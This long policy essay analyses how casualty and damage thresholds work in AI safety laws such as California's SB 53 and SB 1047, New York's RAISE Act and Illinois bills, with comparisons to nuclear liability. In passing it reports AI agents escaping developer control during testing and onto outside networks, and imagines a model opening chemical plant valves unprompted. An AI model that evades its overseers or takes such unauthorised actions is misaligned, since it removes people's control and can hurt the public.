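The figure also affects which employees can safely report concerns about their company. SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against a covered employee who reports that a catastrophic risk from the company's activities poses a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety, or who reports a violation of the law's rules for developers. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe the information, and can take it to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people within the company.

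A high figure therefore protects fewer disclosures about danger. Suppose a safety researcher finds that a model could help someone poison 30 people in an office building, and a manager ignores the warning. If the researcher has no reason to think the attack could harm more than 50, the first rule doesn't protect a report to the Attorney General about the danger, but it would if the legislature cut the figure to 20.

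The second rule may still help, since the researcher can report the company if it breaks a promise in its framework to deal with attacks of this size. California's general whistleblower law also protects employees who report violations of law, whatever their job. The severity threshold matters most when a danger involves no broken rule, which could easily happen with a new technology.

The first rule might not protect an employee who reports a risk, even one above the threshold. For example, a model that could steal $2 billion from banks without human oversight would pose a catastrophic risk under SB 53, but a court might not consider the theft a danger to public health or safety.

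Here an employee can lose their job because of a missed trigger, while a false one usually means that an official reads a mistaken warning. That is a strong reason for a low figure. The employee also has less information than the company, and shouldn't have to estimate whether an attack would injure 45 people or 55 before calling the Attorney General.

Changing the figure, even to ten, would not help workers whom the law leaves out, such as contractors who test models for a frontier developer. SB 53's special protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and legislators removed contractors from an earlier draft. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises the late amendments that narrowed eligibility.

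### When low thresholds produce useless reports

Besides the expense of writing more reports, a low threshold can make it harder for readers to find the information that matters. In *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), the US Supreme Court considered which facts a company must disclose when it asks shareholders to vote. The appeals court had included any fact that a reasonable shareholder *might* consider important. The Supreme Court found this threshold too low and required a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder *would* consider the fact important. Otherwise, it warned, managers who feared liability might "bury the shareholders in an avalanche of trivial information".

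The same could happen with transparency reports. Some system cards already run to more than 200 pages, and a reader looking for the one worrying test result gains little from 40 more pages on minor hazards. This problem matters less for incident reports, because officials can sort them by severity and ask follow-up questions.

The economist Előd Takáts modeled a related problem, how banks report suspected money laundering, in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011). A bank can never be sure whether a payment is criminal. It can be fined for not reporting a payment that turns out to be criminal, but not for filing a useless report. If the fine is high enough, the bank reports nearly everything. The government then can't tell which reports reflect real suspicion, so it learns almost as little as if the bank had reported nothing. Takáts suggests lower fines and a fee for each report.

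A simplified version shows how this might apply to AI. A developer that cares only about money will report an event if the expected penalty for not reporting it exceeds the cost of reporting. If a report costs $20,000 and the penalty is $1 million, the developer will report any event with more than a 2% chance of leading to a penalty. If the penalty is $10 million, the maximum in an earlier draft of SB 53, it will report any event with more than a 0.2% chance. Cutting the maximum to $1 million therefore made excessive reporting less likely, whatever the casualty figure.

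The Supreme Court's warning also depended on fear of heavy liability. Both arguments are strongest against a low threshold combined with a large penalty for failing to report, but SB 53's penalty is small for a company with more than $500 million in revenue.

The small number of AI companies also keeps the volume of reports manageable. American financial institutions file more than four million suspicious activity reports a year, while the experts who drafted the EU code's safety chapter assumed it would apply to only about five to 15 providers. If ten AI developers each sent California 50 incident reports a year, the emergency office would receive about ten a week, which a small team could read. Members of the public can also file reports, but the office can choose whether to review those.

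### When penalties are too small

Small penalties could have the opposite effect. Suppose a company expects an incident report to lead to $3 million in legal fees and lost business. A $1 million penalty then gives it no financial reason to report, even if it is certain to be caught. Its managers may still report because they want to obey the law or fear a scandal if someone else reveals the incident. But the company might look harder for a reading of "catastrophic risk" that excludes the event.

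The risk of a lawsuit makes this worse. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation into the break-in, as Mission Local reported, and then sued OpenAI in November. Other developers may conclude that anything they tell the government could help a plaintiff. Under the EU code, a report is "not an admission of wrongdoing". SB 53 exempts incident reports from public records requests, but it has no similar statement and doesn't bar their use in court.

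There is little sign so far that California is receiving too many reports. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", Mission Local reported. From January 2027, the emergency office must send the legislature and the governor an anonymised annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed, which should help to answer the question.

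The EU is a better test of the objection because it combines a low threshold with much larger fines, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $20 billion in turnover could owe $600 million. Under Takáts's model we would expect a flood of reports, yet the public disputes so far have been about missing and possibly late ones. The Commission has been able to impose these fines only since August 2026, so companies may become more cautious once it has imposed one.

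A very low threshold could overwhelm officials even with only ten companies. A developer that runs millions of agent sessions might record thousands of small rule violations a month, and separate reports on each would be almost useless. The EU code lets companies combine similar incidents within the reporting period. Arnold and Llerena suggest periodic reports with aggregated data for less urgent events, and a short initial notice when a full report would interfere with fixing the problem.

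Another approach is to let people report minor incidents voluntarily. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), a study of nine cases from safety-critical industries, considers mandatory thresholds, voluntary channels and near misses together. In American aviation, airlines must notify investigators of accidents and certain serious incidents, while pilots can report smaller mistakes confidentially to a system run by NASA. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty.

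SB 53 encourages voluntary reports only for models below its computing threshold, and it offers nothing in return. Without setting a casualty figure, California could require developers to promptly report stolen model weights and models' escapes onto outside networks, even when nobody gets hurt, and to summarize smaller failures each quarter.

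## Setting a figure for liability and penalties

The simplest reason to set a higher figure for liability than for reports is that losing a lawsuit can cost a developer hundreds of millions of dollars, while sending the state an unnecessary incident report wastes a few days of staff time. Critics of SB 1047 gave several more reasons, some with better evidence than others.

### What the critics of SB 1047 feared

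In a letter of 23 July 2024 to the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee, Anthropic (2024) objected that the state could sue for large sums "even if no actual harm has occurred". Anthropic did not estimate the sums, but the bill tied the maximum penalty to the cost of the model, so the penalty for even the cheapest model it covered could have reached about $10 million.

Critics also had reason to fear that juries would judge developers with hindsight. A jury that has heard how 60 people died may think the developer should obviously have run one more test, even if no expert would have asked for it beforehand. Salib (2025), in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand*, reports that Dean Ball and Alan Rozenshtein, two writers on AI policy, complained that SB 1047 did not spell out its requirements clearly enough. The vaguer a requirement is, the more a jury has to decide for itself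 after a disaster. Anthropic had some evidence that clear requirements are hard to write. Its leaders spent months drafting the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, but applying it to a first product launch still "uncovered many ambiguities". This is only one company's experience, but it is easier to believe because it is specific and slightly embarrassing to the company.

Liability is also disputed when a customer does the harm. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, argued in *Fortune* in August 2024 that the bill would punish developers for other people's misuse, since no developer can predict every use of a model. She based this on the nature of the technology rather than on cases. Anthropic's July letter took up a similar point and partly answered it. A court would rightly not hold a laptop maker liable for a terrorist attack planned on its product, because the maker has no realistic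 way to prevent the attack. An AI developer can train its model to refuse, so Anthropic thought developers should have to investigate catastrophic misuse and take reasonable measures against it. Training a model to refuse works for requests it can recognise as harmful, but less well if an attacker splits the plan into 20 harmless-looking questions.

Finally, critics feared that companies would abandon useful releases. Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm, told Senator Wiener that the bill would "hinder innovation and investment". The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) asked for a veto on similar grounds and cited a McKinsey estimate of what generative AI will contribute to the economy. The estimate gives an idea of the total value at stake, but not of how much a liability rule would reduce it.

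OpenAI's behaviour suggests that lawsuits alone don't stop a large company from releasing models. MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025) reports that seven suits filed that November accused the company of releasing GPT-4o too early. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex three months later. But a smaller company could drop a project without the public hearing about it, so the fear that liability deters developers could be justified and still be hard to document.

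The critics were objecting to a bill that already defined critical harm as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. A higher figure would not have helped them much. Suppose a company expects to face ten suits over accidents that did $10 million of damage each and one suit over a $1 billion disaster. A $500 million minimum removes the ten small suits, which account for about 9% of the total damage. The company still faces the $1 billion suit, which could ruin it and would have the angriest jury.

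### Victims below the figure

The best reply to the critics is that negligence law already covers single injuries. People are now suing AI companies under it and related laws, without having to show that there were 50 other victims. The seven California suits include wrongful death claims. The National Law Review describes another California suit, which alleges that ChatGPT enabled a murder-suicide, and a federal complaint by the family of a victim of the 2025 shooting at Florida State University.

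A statute might give victims of AI accidents a new right to sue, but only if an incident hurts more than 50 people. The victims of an accident that hurts 30 would sue for negligence instead. If the legislature raised the minimum to 500, the victims of an accident that hurts 200 would also sue for negligence. In both cases the victims still sue the developer, but they lose whatever the new claim would have added to a negligence claim.

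How much the figure matters depends on how much stronger the new claim is than those victims already have. If the statute only repeats that developers must take reasonable care, falling below the minimum makes almost no difference to victims or the company. If the statute lets victims win without proving carelessness, the minimum could decide who gets paid. This assumes that the statute leaves older rights alone, as SB 1047 and SB 53 both do, rather than replacing them, which would shield companies from liability.

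Older law is not always a good substitute. According to the National Law Review, developers may argue that the usual tests for defective design don't suit AI, because nobody can trace a particular answer to a particular piece of programming. If courts accept this, the victims of an accident that harms 200 people could have no practical claim. That risk is a reason to set a low minimum or none.

### What a new statute can add

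A statute can add a public enforcer. Suppose an AI agent steals $40 from each of five million bank customers. Hardly anyone would hire a lawyer over $40, though a law firm might organise a class action. An Attorney General could sue over the whole $200 million. A $1 billion minimum would rule out the Attorney General's suit, even though victims most need someone to sue for them in cases like this.

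If a developer skips a safety test and no harm results, nobody can sue for negligence, but a statute can allow a penalty. Requiring a minimum number of actual casualties would defeat the purpose of such a penalty. A severity threshold can still limit which dangers the test must cover, but the legislator is then setting a figure for a planning duty, so the arguments for a low figure apply. The legislator can set the size of the penalty separately.

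A statute can also let the state ask a court to stop a release or order a safeguard before any harm occurs. This power worried Anthropic most, and the company's letters show that it has little to do with the figure.

### Anthropic's two letters

In July 2024 Anthropic opposed SB 1047 as it stood and offered to support it if the legislature made a long list of changes. The company wanted developers to write and publish a safety protocol but decide its contents themselves. Under its proposal, the state could act before any harm only if a developer failed to write, publish or carry out its protocol, if it made materially false statements about it, or if there was an imminent catastrophic risk. After a catastrophe, a court would consider the quality of the protocol in deciding whether the developer had taken reasonable care. A developer with a poor protocol could share liability even for an attack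 carried out by someone else.

In the letter, Anthropic argued that officials might be wrong about which precautions work, since researchers were still finding out. It said developers knew more, and the threat of liability would push them to use what they knew. It also presented this as fair to companies that doubt catastrophic risk, because they could skip the precautions "at their own peril". But the public would bear the risk too, because a company whose model killed thousands of people could go bankrupt and leave most of the damages unpaid. This is the main argument for letting the state step in earlier.

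Anthropic asked for changes to the definition, such as removing the catch-all for comparable harms, but did not object to the $500 million figure.

In August the legislature adopted many of the proposals. It dropped the planned Frontier Model Division, an agency that would have issued guidance on safety protocols, and limited the largest penalty to cases of actual harm or an imminent threat. On 21 August Anthropic (2024) told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", though the company wasn't certain. It still disliked the Attorney General's power to seek court orders before any harm, which it called "a vector for overreach", and worried that auditors would have to judge whether a developer had taken reasonable care. Two days earlier, however, House Science Committee Democrats (2024) had written that the bill still had "substantial problems" in its underlying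 construction.

| Text | Severity threshold | What the state could do before anyone was hurt |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, July 2024 | Mass casualties or $500 million | Seek large penalties over an inadequate protocol |
| Anthropic's proposal | The same | Act on a missing or neglected protocol, a false statement or an imminent catastrophe |
| SB 1047, final text | The same | Seek a court order over any violation, and the largest penalty only if there was an imminent threat |
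| SB 53 | More than 50 people or $1 billion | Seek up to $1 million per violation, for instance if a developer ignores its own framework |

Anthropic moved from opposition to cautious approval while the figure stayed the same. Raising the figure to $5 billion in July would not have resolved the company's objection, because the state could still have sued over a protocol it considered inadequate. Under Anthropic's own version, the state could not have dictated what a protocol contains, even if the figure had been cut to $50 million.

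SB 53 largely follows the parts of the proposal about publishing a plan and being honest about it, but leaves out the clause on liability after a catastrophe, which Anthropic had called the core of its proposal. That omission might matter because, as the August letter explains, if the law requires only transparency, a company can publish a very weak plan and face nothing worse than public disapproval. Existing negligence law partly addresses this problem, since a jury can already consider a company's own safety rules. A jury could also have done so for accidents below $500 million under Anthropic's version, so the figure in its liability clause would probably have made little difference.

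### Frazier and Salib on New York's penalties

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislators passed in June 2025 still banned risky releases and set penalties of $10 million and $30 million. It also required developers to adopt "appropriate" safeguards against an unreasonable risk of disaster. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar, opposed the bill in the online magazine *Lawfare*, and Peter Salib, a law professor, replied there.

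By Salib's account, Frazier had four objections:

- The penalties might be too small for large companies and too large for small ones.
- The Attorney General would have too few resources and would use them badly.
- Words such as "appropriate" and "unreasonable" were ambiguous.
- There might not be enough independent auditors.

None of the four is about the number of casualties.

Salib replies that these objections would apply to almost any law, because every regulator has a limited budget and every fixed fine hurts a small company more than a large one. Salib also thinks a flexible standard has advantages when nobody yet knows the best precautions. The bill barred private suits, applied only to companies that spent at least $100 million on training, and capped penalties at a level Salib thought unlikely to ruin them.

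The same fixed penalty can be serious for one company and trivial for another. A $10 million penalty is a tenth of a $100 million training budget, which would hurt the company but probably not bankrupt it. For a company with Anthropic's $131 billion on hand, it is less than 0.01% of that money. Changing the severity threshold would not address this difference, but a legislature could scale the maximum penalty to the company's revenue or, as SB 1047 did, to the cost of the model.

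Limited enforcement resources are one reason to set a severity threshold. If a state has three lawyers who understand AI, a threshold of 50 people keeps them focused on the larger dangers. A legislator could get much the same result by trusting the Attorney General to ignore trivial cases, but a figure in the statute also reassures companies that a future Attorney General won't pursue them over minor risks.

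Salib's reply is weaker on ambiguity because, although all laws contain vague words, vagueness does more harm in some clauses than in others. A developer unsure what counts as an "appropriate" section in a safety plan can write an extra page, but one unsure what counts as an "unreasonable" risk under a ban on release may have to hold back a product.

Salib also warned that rejecting bills like RAISE and SB 1047 would probably lead to worse laws or none. California passed SB 53 three months later, so the veto of SB 1047 did not leave the state without a law, though people who wanted stronger duties may well consider SB 53 worse. Salib was right to doubt that Congress would act soon. It had still not passed a comprehensive bill in November 2026, as Barmann (2026) notes in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*. New York's 2026 amendment addressed some of Frazier's objections by dropping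 the ban and cutting the penalties, but it also lowered the casualty figure.

### What insurers can price

Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that heavier liability would make most AI systems much safer, whatever the figure. Companies that fear lawsuits buy insurance, so insurers would decide which safeguards to require. Schwarcz and Wolff base their pessimism about insurers on the cyber insurance market.

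Cyber insurers started with little data, because companies did not have to report most attacks. At first they mainly covered breaches of personal data, which state laws required companies to disclose. In 2019 and 2020, an unexpected surge of ransomware claims led insurers to double or triple many premiums. They also had trouble telling careful customers from careless ones, because they relied on long questionnaires that missed technical details. They mostly set premiums by a company's revenue or industry, so a company that spent more on security often paid the same premium as one that didn't.

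Even after an attack, insurers learned less than they might have. The lawyers they hired to oversee investigations sometimes didn't want a record of which safeguards had been in place, because a plaintiff could use it in court. Liability can therefore suppress some of the information that would help prevent the next incident. Schwarcz and Wolff prefer SB 53's approach because a disclosure duty is meant to bring such information out.

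They make an exception for risks such as crashes by self-driving cars, which are visible and frequent enough for insurers to model reliably. A high severity threshold in a liability statute, such as a minimum of 50 casualties, would exclude nearly all the small accidents that insurers can learn from and keep the rare disasters for which they have almost no data. One failure in a widely used model could also produce thousands of claims at once, and insurers cannot spread a loss like that across customers who all depend on the same model.

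The argument is stronger against insurance than against liability. A company that can't buy insurance but has $100 billion of its own to lose still has a reason to be careful. Schwarcz and Wolff also concede that regulators face many of the same problems as insurers when choosing safeguards.

They wrongly describe SB 53's $1 million limit as the most a company can be penalised for an incident above the severity threshold. The limit applies to each violation, with or without an incident, and SB 53 doesn't cap the damages that victims can win under other law.

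### The nuclear figure of five

American nuclear law has a severity threshold for liability, and it is much lower than the ones in AI bills. People hurt by an accident at a nuclear plant normally have to prove that someone was negligent. Under the Price-Anderson Act, they don't have to if the Nuclear Regulatory Commission declares an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence". The defendants also can't argue that a victim contributed to the injury, and victims get longer to sue. Victims must still prove that they suffered harm, that the accident caused it, and how much it cost.

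The criteria, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Extraordinary Nuclear Occurrences*, date from 1968 and have two parts. The Commission must first find that a substantial amount of radiation or radioactive material left the site. A whole-body dose of more than 20 rem (a unit of radiation exposure) to a person outside the plant is one way to meet this test. The Commission must then find substantial damage outside the plant, and meeting the criterion in any row of this table is enough for that finding.

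| Type of harm outside the plant | Minimum |
|---|---|
| Deaths, or people in hospital with radiation or similar injuries, within 30 days | 5 people |
| Damage to any one person | $2.5 million |
| Total damage | $5 million |
| Damage of at least $5,000 each to 50 or more people | $1 million in total |

Five casualties is about a tenth of SB 53's figure, and $5 million is a two-hundredth of its $1 billion. Adjusted for inflation since 1968, the $5 million would be roughly $45 million today, still far below $1 billion. So a low figure for a stronger form of liability is conceivable, even in an industry that politicians wanted to encourage.

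The first real test was the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. More than a year later, in its *Determination* (1980), the Nuclear Regulatory Commission acknowledged that the accident was extraordinary in the everyday sense but found that it did not meet the legal definition because too little radiation had escaped. The staff calculated the dose for an imaginary person who kept moving to wherever the radiation was highest, and even their upper estimates were between one twenty-fifth and one quarter of the required levels. The largest dose to any real person was probably about 0.075 rem.

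The Commission made no finding on damage. Evacuation had cost people money, but much of the other damage claimed was anxiety, lost business and lower house prices, which were hard to add up and which Congress might not have meant to include. By 2000, payments for damages and expenses, mostly because of the evacuation, had passed $70 million, more than 14 times the $5 million figure. The radiation test had kept victims from the easier route to compensation, but many people were still paid.

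In 1979 Public Citizen's lawyers and an allied group asked the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to relax the criteria. One later proposal would have cut the whole-body dose threshold from 20 rem to 5, to match the levels at which officials begin protective measures such as evacuation. The Commission's *Criteria for an Extraordinary Nuclear Occurrence* (2000) rejected this because the emergency levels had "different objectives". At 5 rem people don't normally show symptoms of radiation sickness, but evacuating them can still make sense. A utility official also warned that a lower threshold would raise insurance premiums and might eventually make cover unavailable.

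The nuclear example directly supports the claim about AI thresholds, because a regulator measured the same danger in the same unit and kept a lower figure for protecting people than for making lawsuits easier. The figure for lawsuits only determines whether victims get the easier kind of claim, and below it they can still sue under ordinary negligence law. An AI statute could copy this by setting no minimum for a negligence suit and a minimum of five or ten people for a claim that doesn't require proof of negligence.

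Nuclear law also had a pool of insurance, industry money and government backing, which AI law lacks. The pool stood at $560 million when the Commission ruled. If a legislature made it easier for victims to win against an AI company without arranging a similar pool, they might win judgments that nobody could pay. A precise threshold also doesn't guarantee a quick decision. Public Citizen complained in *21 Years Later, Government Denies Three Mile Island Accident Was Extraordinary* (2000) that the Commission had taken 21 years to respond to its petition.

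### California's case against OpenAI

When Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack, the complaint's caption cited two older laws, the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, but not SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Public nuisance law covers interference with rights shared by a community or a substantial number of people. The word "substantial" is the closest either law comes to a severity threshold, but it refers to how many people the nuisance affects, and the law does not specify a number.

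This suits the facts, because nobody was physically hurt and the attackers reached only five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The California Attorney General instead bases much of the case on risk and misleading statements. In the complaint, he accuses OpenAI of assuring the public that it tested models under strict control while it ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. He also argues that businesses and governments shouldn't have to pay to protect themselves from a company's unsafe experiments. At a press conference, Barmann reports, Bonta said "don't build or test things that can hurt people without proper safeguards". He gave the examples of cars and toys, for which the duty doesn't depend on harm to at least 50 people.

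SB 53's figure could still matter indirectly, because a practice can be "unlawful" under the Unfair Competition Law if it violates another statute. If the state argued that OpenAI violated SB 53 by not reporting the attack, it would have to show that the attack was a critical safety incident, and it would face the arguments about catastrophic risk again. It can avoid them by proving instead that OpenAI misled its customers.

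The older law already supplies much of what a new statute could add: a public enforcer, penalties that don't require an injured plaintiff, and court orders to prevent future harm. In the same month, four advocacy organisations sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same law, in the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). Although they want only court orders, they must show that they lost money or property, a requirement that applies to private plaintiffs but not to the Attorney General.

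Like California, Florida has tried this. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) describes a June suit that combines negligence, strict liability, public nuisance and consumer protection law, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. These cases are at an early stage, and a court may decide that nuisance law in particular doesn't cover such claims.

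The penalty in the California case is only $2,500 per violation for each defendant, a four-hundredth of SB 53's maximum, but the total depends on what the court counts as a violation. Xinhua reports that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, and had publicly disclosed only 27. If each of 80 incidents counts as one violation by each of the two defendants, the total is $400,000. If the court instead counts each of the roughly 700 agents in the Hugging Face attack, the total is about $3.5 million. California courts have sometimes counted each person a company misled, and a million misled customers would bring the maximum to $5 billion. The judge would also consider how serious the misconduct was and how much the company owns, so a penalty of that size is unlikely.

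The attack hurt no one, whether the total penalty is $400,000 or $5 billion. A legislator who wants to protect companies from ruinous penalties would do better to define what counts as one violation, or to cap the total for related violations, as SB 1047 did for auditors.

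## When the figure limits government power or grants immunity

A low severity threshold usually makes an AI law stricter for developers, because their duties then cover more dangers. But legislators can also use a casualty figure to decide when a company is immune from lawsuits, and lowering that figure makes the law more lenient. Who gains depends on the clause:

| What the figure decides | What happens if legislators lower it | Who gains | Who loses |
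|---|---|---|---|
| Which dangers a company must plan for or report | The company has to cover smaller disasters | People whom a smaller disaster could hurt | The developer, which has more work |
| When the government may block a model | The government can act on smaller dangers | Officials, and people whom the model could hurt | The developer and its customers |
| When a developer is immune from suits | The immunity covers smaller disasters | The developer and its insurers | Victims |
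| Which local or state rules a law overrides | The law also overrides rules about smaller dangers | Developers that want one set of rules | Cities or states that want stricter rules |

### The Illinois liability shield

Senator Bill Cunningham introduced SB 3444 in the Illinois Senate on 4 February 2026. Cutinello, in the Illinois news site the Daily Line, describes it as an OpenAI initiative. The bill contained a liability shield, which protects a company from lawsuits over harms for which it would otherwise be liable.

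The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026) defined "critical harm" as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a human did it. A developer would not have been liable for critical harm if the developer had not caused it intentionally or recklessly, had published a safety protocol and followed it before releasing the model, and had published a transparency report at release.

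Suppose a model opens the valves at a chemical plant without anyone telling it to, and a court finds that the developer was careless but not reckless. If 99 people die and nobody else is seriously hurt, the families can sue for negligence. At an assumed $10 million per death, the damages come to $990 million. If 100 people die, the developer owes nothing, provided it has published its documents and followed its protocol.

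Cutting SB 3444's figure from 100 to 20 would have extended this protection to accidents that hurt between 20 and 99 people. Raising it to 10,000 would have left nearly all victims free to sue. So a legislator who wanted developers to pay for the harm they cause should have preferred a higher figure, or no such protection.

The rest of SB 3444's definition also had the opposite of its usual effect. SB 1047 counted a model's conduct only if the equivalent human crime required at least gross negligence. SB 3444 also included crimes of ordinary negligence. In a safety plan, that would have meant more dangers to cover, but here it meant more immunity. Unlike SB 53's definition, SB 3444's also didn't require the harm to come from a single incident. A developer facing suits over three accidents with 40 victims each might have argued that they added up to one critical harm with 120 victims. A court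 might have rejected that argument, but under most AI laws a company's lawyers would argue instead that the harm was smaller.

### What a developer had to do for the protection

The shield would have helped careless developers most, because a developer that took reasonable care already has a good defence against a negligence suit. *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) quotes Anat Lior, an expert on AI liability at Drexel University, as saying that companies engaged in highly dangerous activities don't usually escape liability just because they didn't cause harm intentionally or recklessly. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, called the approach "pretty indefensible" because developers would get near-total protection from suits over extreme events in return for very little.

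The conditions were light. The bill required a developer to follow its protocol "prior to the release" of the model, so a company that promised to monitor its model for misuse but stopped a month after release could have argued that it still qualified. A developer also didn't need to publish either document for a new model if it could not reasonably foresee any material difference from one it had already evaluated in a similar way.

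A developer with a similar protocol could also have met the publication requirements by agreeing to follow the European Union's code of practice or by signing an agreement with a federal agency. The agreement had to give the agency access to the developer's models for testing, but no model had to pass a test.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Wired that the bill would reduce the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology. The better argument for a liability shield is that fear of ruinous lawsuits can keep useful models off the market, a loss represented by K in the break-even formula. A supporter could add that the threat of a lawsuit does little to deter harm too large for a company to pay for.

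SB 3444's immunity started at $1 billion, and the largest developers can pay many times that. A company with $100 billion could pay for a $5 billion disaster, so the threat of a suit would give it a reason to prevent one. The immunity would have removed that threat. The bill also had no fund for victims, unlike American nuclear law. A legislator mainly worried about bankruptcies could have capped damages at a share of the company's assets, so that victims would still receive something.

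SB 3444 never reached a vote in the full Senate. The Illinois General Assembly's official record, *SB3444* (2026), shows that the Senate extended the bill's deadline three times and sent it back to the Assignments Committee on 22 May. SB 315, which Illinois enacted in July, grants no such immunity.

### The bill Anthropic supported instead

In April 2026 Anthropic publicly opposed SB 3444. Cesar Fernandez, who runs its relations with state and local governments, called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability", according to Munis. This description overstated the bill's reach, because a company would still have been liable for accidents below the threshold.

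Anthropic supported Illinois's SB 3261, which would have required frontier developers and large chatbot providers to write, follow and publish a plan for public safety and child protection (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3261*, 2026). The Attorney General would have set up a way for companies and the public to report safety incidents. According to Munis, the bill's casualty threshold for catastrophic risk was 50 people killed or seriously injured.

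The casualty figure in SB 3261, which Anthropic supported, was half the one in SB 3444, which OpenAI supported, but lowering it would have had opposite effects in the two bills. Cutting the figure to 25 in SB 3261 would have given developers more to plan for and report, while the same change in SB 3444 would have given them more protection. Swapping the two figures would have made both bills better for developers.

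SB 3261 also had a liability clause with no high casualty figure; harm to one child was enough, as harm to one person is in negligence law. Munis reports that a developer would have been liable if its model caused a child's death, bodily injury or severe emotional distress.

### Anthropic's draft federal bill

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The bill included a blocking power, which would let the government stop a model from being released or used. According to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026), the government could use this power only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack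 or a model evading its developer's controls.

Anthropic's draft uses SB 53's figures to limit what the government can do. If a model could help someone poison 40 people, SB 53 lets the developer leave that danger out of its safety framework. Under Anthropic's draft, the government could not use the new power at all in that case. Lowering the figure to ten would let officials act in more cases, so people who want a strong regulator should prefer a lower figure here, while developers have a reason to prefer a higher one.

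According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in the District of Columbia before it could block a model. An independent evaluator who found an imminent risk would have to tell Commerce within 72 hours, but Commerce would still need to make its own detailed case.

*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports that under the draft bill, the judge would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators. Judges often give some weight to an agency's technical expertise, but under the draft, a judge who heard two experts disagree about whether a model could design a virus would have to work out which was right. The judge would also have to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, its users and the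 public. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, pointed out that the draft did not also tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

### Why proof may matter more than the figure

SB 53 concerns a "foreseeable and material" risk, while the draft requires one that is foreseeable and imminent. Suppose a company is about to release a model that could guide a novice through making a biological weapon, but the work would take a year. The danger may be foreseeable and material. Whether it is imminent depends on if the word refers to the attack, which is a year away, or to the release, after which it may be too late to stop the attack.

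Anthropic has compared its proposal to the emergency powers in workplace safety law, which offer one possible meaning of "imminent". Under section 13 of the Occupational Safety and Health Act, a danger is imminent if it could reasonably be expected to cause death or serious physical harm immediately, or before ordinary enforcement could remove it. If a judge read the draft this way, the release of the model might count as an imminent danger, because later enforcement could not take the knowledge back from the novice. Section 13 also sets no minimum number of victims, so a danger to one worker is enough.

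The judge would also have to decide how probable the harm must be. Suppose Commerce's experts think a model creates a 20% chance of an attack with more than ten casualties, a 15% chance of one with more than 50, and a 10% chance of one with more than 500. If the judge will block a model only when the harm is more likely than not, the government loses whether the figure is ten, 50 or 500. If a 10% chance is enough, the government wins at all three figures. In this example, the choice of figure affects the result only if the judge requires a probability between 10% and 20%.

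In the earlier break-even example, a ban on release needed a threshold of about $56 billion when the chance of an incident was 1%. A case-by-case power is easier to justify because the government uses it only after it has evidence about a particular model. If that evidence indicates a 20% chance of an incident, the break-even severity falls to about $2.8 billion.

A short order could justify a much lower figure. Suppose it lasts 30 days, costs $40 million, and prevents as much harm because the developer uses the time to fix its safeguards. The break-even severity is then about $220 million. Legislators could therefore set a low figure and a modest standard of proof for the first month, and require stronger evidence of a larger danger if the government wants to keep the model off the market after that.

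In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that the government must be able to take a model down before arguing about it, because some AI disasters would be irreversible. He notes that even workplace safety law allows an emergency court order without notice to the company.

The main argument for limiting this power is that officials could abuse it. Anthropic has particular reason to worry because in June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to stop foreign nationals from using its Fable 5 model. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026), a researcher at LawAI, explains that in practice the order forced Anthropic to withdraw the model from the public without due process. Bullock also considers the government's legal authority for the order potentially questionable.

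A high casualty figure gives only weak protection against this kind of abuse, because an official acting in bad faith can predict 60 deaths as easily as ten. Requiring the official to show evidence to a judge is a better safeguard, even with a low figure. A law could also keep the judge but drop some of the other obstacles, for example by letting the court give weight to an independent evaluator's findings.

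### Anthropic's reply and its June framework

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered the critics in a public statement that Mowshowitz quotes. Cimino said that the power to halt a model was substantial and needed protection against abuse, but agreed that the standard of proof must not be so high that the government could never use the power. Cimino also said that the company had taken the severity threshold directly from California law and that it was probably time to re-evaluate it.

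Copying a figure makes sense when several laws impose the same duty, but California's legislators chose a threshold of 50 people for a law about plans and reports. They never had to decide whether a danger to 40 people should justify a court order.

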